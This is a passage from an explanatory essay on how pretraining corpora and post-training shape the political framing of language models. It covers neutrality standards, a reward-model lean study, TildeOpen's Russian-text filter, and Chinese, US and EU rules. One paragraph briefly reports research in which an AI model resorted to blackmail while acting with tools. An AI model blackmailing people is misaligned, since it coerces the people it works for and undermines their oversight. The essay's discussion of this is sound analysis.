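The team also tested the idea by fine-tuning Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on up to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but deteriorated faster before levelling off. The team found the same pattern when they used positive and negative film reviews instead of safe and unsafe answers. In further tests, larger models and those with more pretraining declined more steeply at first.

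The researchers trained the model on the opposite behaviour, so these results don't show that a model drifts back by itself. Ji and colleagues measured sentiment and safety, not political stance or framing. If they are right, elasticity should preserve what is common in a corpus, which may not include a small planted slant. That could be why Graf and colleagues' larger models kept less of the slant planted in them.

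### Topics that post-training covers and topics it misses

The choice of fine-tuning data mattered a lot in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment but surprisingly little in Rosser and Lee's. A likely reason is that WildChat and Alpaca include answers about subjects like immigration, so a model can learn a stance from them. Coding problems rarely offer a stance on such subjects, so the model relies on what it learned earlier.

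Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar limit in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, December 2026). The team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues investigated fits this description, since safety training based on conversations hadn't carried over to a model acting on its own with tools.

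Post-training may also have less effect in languages other than English. It is mostly done in English, which could help explain why American models are more favourable to China's government in Chinese. Long conversations could also weaken a trained default, because the user's wording makes up a growing share of the prompt, but none of these studies measured that.

On a subject that post-training covers well, such as abortion, the example answers probably determine whether an assistant takes a side. They may not determine the rest of the frame, since a balanced answer can still use only one frame.

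On a subject that post-training doesn't cover, such as a boundary dispute between two villages, the assistant might use the same balanced format, but the names, causes and remedies in its answer would come mostly from the pretraining corpus. This is an inference, because these studies measured stances, values and behaviour rather than frames. If it is right, audits based on famous controversies mostly test post-training, and the corpus's effect should be clearer in answers about obscure disputes, especially in languages that developers' example answers rarely use.

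## Can a training corpus be made neutral, and who decides?

If post-training does not address many obscure disputes, a model's answers on them depend on its pretraining corpus. A developer who wants those answers to be neutral then has to decide what mix of text would be neutral. The corpus could mirror what people publish or what the public believes, give every side equal weight, or favour accurate text. It could also keep many viewpoints and let the prompt select among them.

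### Five standards for one protest

Suppose that 70% of the articles about the clearing of the central square use the public-order frame and 30% use the repression frame. In a national poll, 55% of people see the clearing as a return to order, but only 35% do in the city itself. One public-order article in five falsely reports that nobody was injured, and one repression article in twenty falsely reports a death. These invented figures give five different targets.

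| Standard | Share of articles with the public-order frame |
|---|---|
| Mirror what people publish | 70% |
| Mirror what the public believes | 55% (country) or 35% (city) |
| Give sides equal weight | 50% (two sides) or 33% (three sides) |
| Remove inaccurate articles | 66% |
| Keep everything and let the prompt select | 70% |

Building a corpus that mirrors what people publish requires no judgement about content, but the balance of views in it also depends on who can publish. State-coordinated media and newspapers that block crawlers both affect that balance.

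Making a corpus mirror public belief requires choosing which public to mirror, and some questions, such as a boundary dispute between two villages, have no polls to match. Even if the corpus matches a poll, the model's answers may not. If the choice of frame depended on a single token, a frame used in 55% of the text would appear in 73% of answers at a temperature of 0.2.

Equal weight avoids that problem, because an even split stays even at any temperature above zero. But someone has to list the sides. If some writers think the government should have negotiated, their account makes three, and each side's share falls from half to a third. Equal weight also works badly for facts, since it would give the false report of no injuries as much space as the true count.

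Removing the inaccurate articles hardly changes the balance, because two frames can rest on the same facts. Removing only those articles also conflicts with the other standards. To match the national poll by removal alone, a developer would have to remove 33 of every 70 public-order articles, although only 14 contain the false claim.

Keeping everything serves users who ask for a particular viewpoint. But a question that doesn't specify a viewpoint still gets a default answer, which in this case is the 70% that the published articles imply.

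### When accuracy and balance come apart

Favouring accurate text could still help one side across many disputes. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a puzzling case of this in reward models, which score answers during post-training. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, covering facts from Wikipedia, science, questions designed to elicit false answers, and about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by other language models. Each reward model learned to score true statements above false ones.

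The team then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair, one statement left-leaning and the other right-leaning, to match in topic, style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. These scores measure political stance and don't measure how an issue is framed.

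Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the supposedly neutral facts were political. They searched the data by keyword, checked the results by hand, and found political content in about 2% of the questions designed to elicit false answers and in less than 1% of the other sets. This content included 35 science questions about climate change. The team removed it before training, but the lean still appeared.

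The second explanation was style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "not" more often, a reward model could learn to penalise the word. To test this, the team trained a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the result for that set. On the other three sets, its scores had no clear relationship to those of the larger models.

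The results by topic suggest that truth alone doesn't explain the lean either. Left-leaning statements did especially well on climate, renewable energy and labour unions, while right-leaning ones did better on taxation. On climate, the left-leaning statements may have been more accurate, but general science questions contain little that could settle whether unions do more good than harm.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about politicised topics in pretraining. Training on facts could then have brought out an existing lean, much as training on coding problems seems to have done in Olmo 3. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text. But Ceron and colleagues found no significant match between the Pile's stances and Pythia's, so this explanation is also uncertain. One test would be to repeat the training with the true and false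 labels shuffled. If the lean remained, the difference between truth and falsehood could not be its cause.

The experiment shows that a developer who selects only for accuracy can't assume the resulting model will be politically balanced, but it doesn't show that accurate text leans left. The test statements, which GPT-3.5 wrote, also reflect a largely American view of politics, so the lean might look different elsewhere.

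### Documentation instead of balance

Since every standard requires a disputed choice, some researchers care more about documenting a corpus than about balancing it. Ceron and colleagues want policymakers to enforce transparency about training data so that outsiders can use the data to monitor models. They write about models' "stances" rather than "bias" because people often assume a bias needs correcting. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, argues that the choice of sources directly affects a model's answers, so buyers need to know how a developer obtained its data.

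Documentation has limits. A list of sources would show which newspapers supplied the articles about the square, but someone would still have to read the articles to find their frames. It also wouldn't identify much of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found, since most of it was on sites with no known link to a government. Publishing a list doesn't change a model's default frame, either. The best argument for documentation is that, without it, outsiders can't tell which standard a developer followed, if any.

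### TildeOpen's Russian filter

*TildeOpen LLM* documents an unusually explicit choice about what to exclude. Its developers, at the Latvian company Tilde, say EU law obliged them to remove sanctioned outlets. They chose to remove more because the remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda. They used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the documents. The final corpus has about 77 billion tokens of Russian, more than it has of most other languages.

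The developers argue that Russian web pages on these subjects reflect the law more than public opinion. In Russia, publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a December 2022 law restricts what people may say about LGBT rights. A corpus of what Russians publish therefore doesn't accurately represent what they believe. The developers say the other languages in the corpus come from places where people can and do publish competing views on these subjects.

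One objection is that the filter also selects a viewpoint. It removes text by subject, so it deletes articles by Russian-speaking critics of the war as well as by its supporters. "History" also covers far more than Russian law restricts. When someone asks the model about the war in Russian, it must rely mostly on what it learned from other languages, such as Ukrainian, Polish and Latvian, whose writers have their own frames.

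A critic could add that EU sanctions also keep one side's outlets out of the corpus. The two restrictions are not equivalent, since the sanctions apply to named outlets while the Russian law threatens anyone who publicly opposes the war. It is harder to explain why the developers filtered only Russian text this way. The corpus includes 36 billion tokens of Turkish, and Turkey ranks near the bottom of the World Press Freedom Index. The developers' argument could also justify filtering Turkish text on a subject like the Kurdish conflict.

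### Removing text or adding it

A developer can also dilute slanted text by adding text from other viewpoints. Suppose state-aligned outlets wrote 80 of the 100 articles about a subject. Removing 60 of their articles would reduce their share to half, and so would adding 60 articles from other sources. But removal would leave 40 articles on the subject, while addition would bring the total to 160, so a model trained on the larger set should know more about the subject and be better able to explain the government's claims.

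But censorship may have prevented anyone from writing the other 60 articles. TildeOpen's developers showed the model each document at most 2.5 times, to reduce memorisation. Repeating the 20 existing articles up to that limit would reduce the state-aligned share in this example only from 80% to 62%. A developer could make up the difference with translations or synthetic articles, but whoever chose or generated them would also influence the frame.

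In the closest experimental comparison, by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of well-behaved AI improved models' choices much more than removing text about AI did. Those examples closely matched the test questions, so the result is only weak evidence that adding text would work better than removing it for a political dispute.

### What governments require

By late 2026, China, the United States and the European Union all had rules that affect training data or the answers that result from it.

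| | What the rules govern | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| China | Training data and outputs | Outputs, but not the corpus |
| United States | Mainly outputs, and only for models that federal agencies buy | Outputs of publicly available versions, but not most documents that vendors give agencies |
| European Union | Disclosure about training data | The published summary, but not whether it is complete |

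China regulates the corpus most directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and to use training data from lawful sources. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee added numerical limits in its Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services. Under these requirements, developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. They must also have people check at least 4,000 random items from the finished corpus, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

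Incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the country's image both count as unacceptable. If 6% of the posts on a forum fell into such categories, the developer would have to exclude the whole forum, including its posts about football. The document also calls for varied sources, but only within political limits. Developers send their assessments to the regulator, and outsiders can't inspect the corpora.

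China also supplies text to developers. In December 2023 the Cyber Security Association of China, which works under the country's internet regulator, released a Chinese corpus of about 50 billion tokens. That is less than 1% as much text as was used to pretrain Olmo 3, but it could be a much larger share of the Chinese text about politics that a model is trained on.

The American rules cover only government purchases. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this principle's transparency requirement by disclosing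 documents such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

Because that rule includes the word "intentionally," an accidental lean, such as one caused by a quality filter, would not break it. A developer who deliberately rebalanced a corpus might have more to explain.

The order's idea of ideology is also contestable. One of its examples is an image generator that inaccurately changed the race of historical figures such as Vikings, a plain factual error. But the order also lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts of an ideology that displaces truth. A writer who uses either concept to explain a pay gap is proposing a cause, and causes are part of a frame. Ruling out that cause in advance favours frames that use other causes.

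*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the White House budget director, explains how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and "model, system, and/or data cards" (short technical summaries). Because of the "and/or", a vendor can comply without a separate summary of its data. Agencies may also ask about pretraining, work done outside the United States, and bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

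Hickok objects that vendors evaluate themselves, need not name their data sources, and usually receive users' complaints directly, so the public can't check compliance. As of March 2026, enforcement had also been weak. Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that xAI's Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but agencies kept expanding its use.

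Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, put a new contract clause into effect on October 19, 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the agency dropped an earlier ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model so that it answers factual questions accurately. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people could interpret this phrase very differently.

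The Department of Defense kept both of the order's principles. Its guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The GSA clause also requires vendors to disclose whether anyone modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. This would apply to a model adjusted to satisfy China's rules.

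The EU's AI Act sets no standard of political balance for training data. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. A reader could check this list for a known state outlet, but couldn't work out how much weight each source had for a particular subject.

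TildeOpen's developers cite Article 53(1)(d) as a reason for describing their sources and filtering in detail. Their description covers much more than a list of domains, and without it critics could not question the Russian filter.
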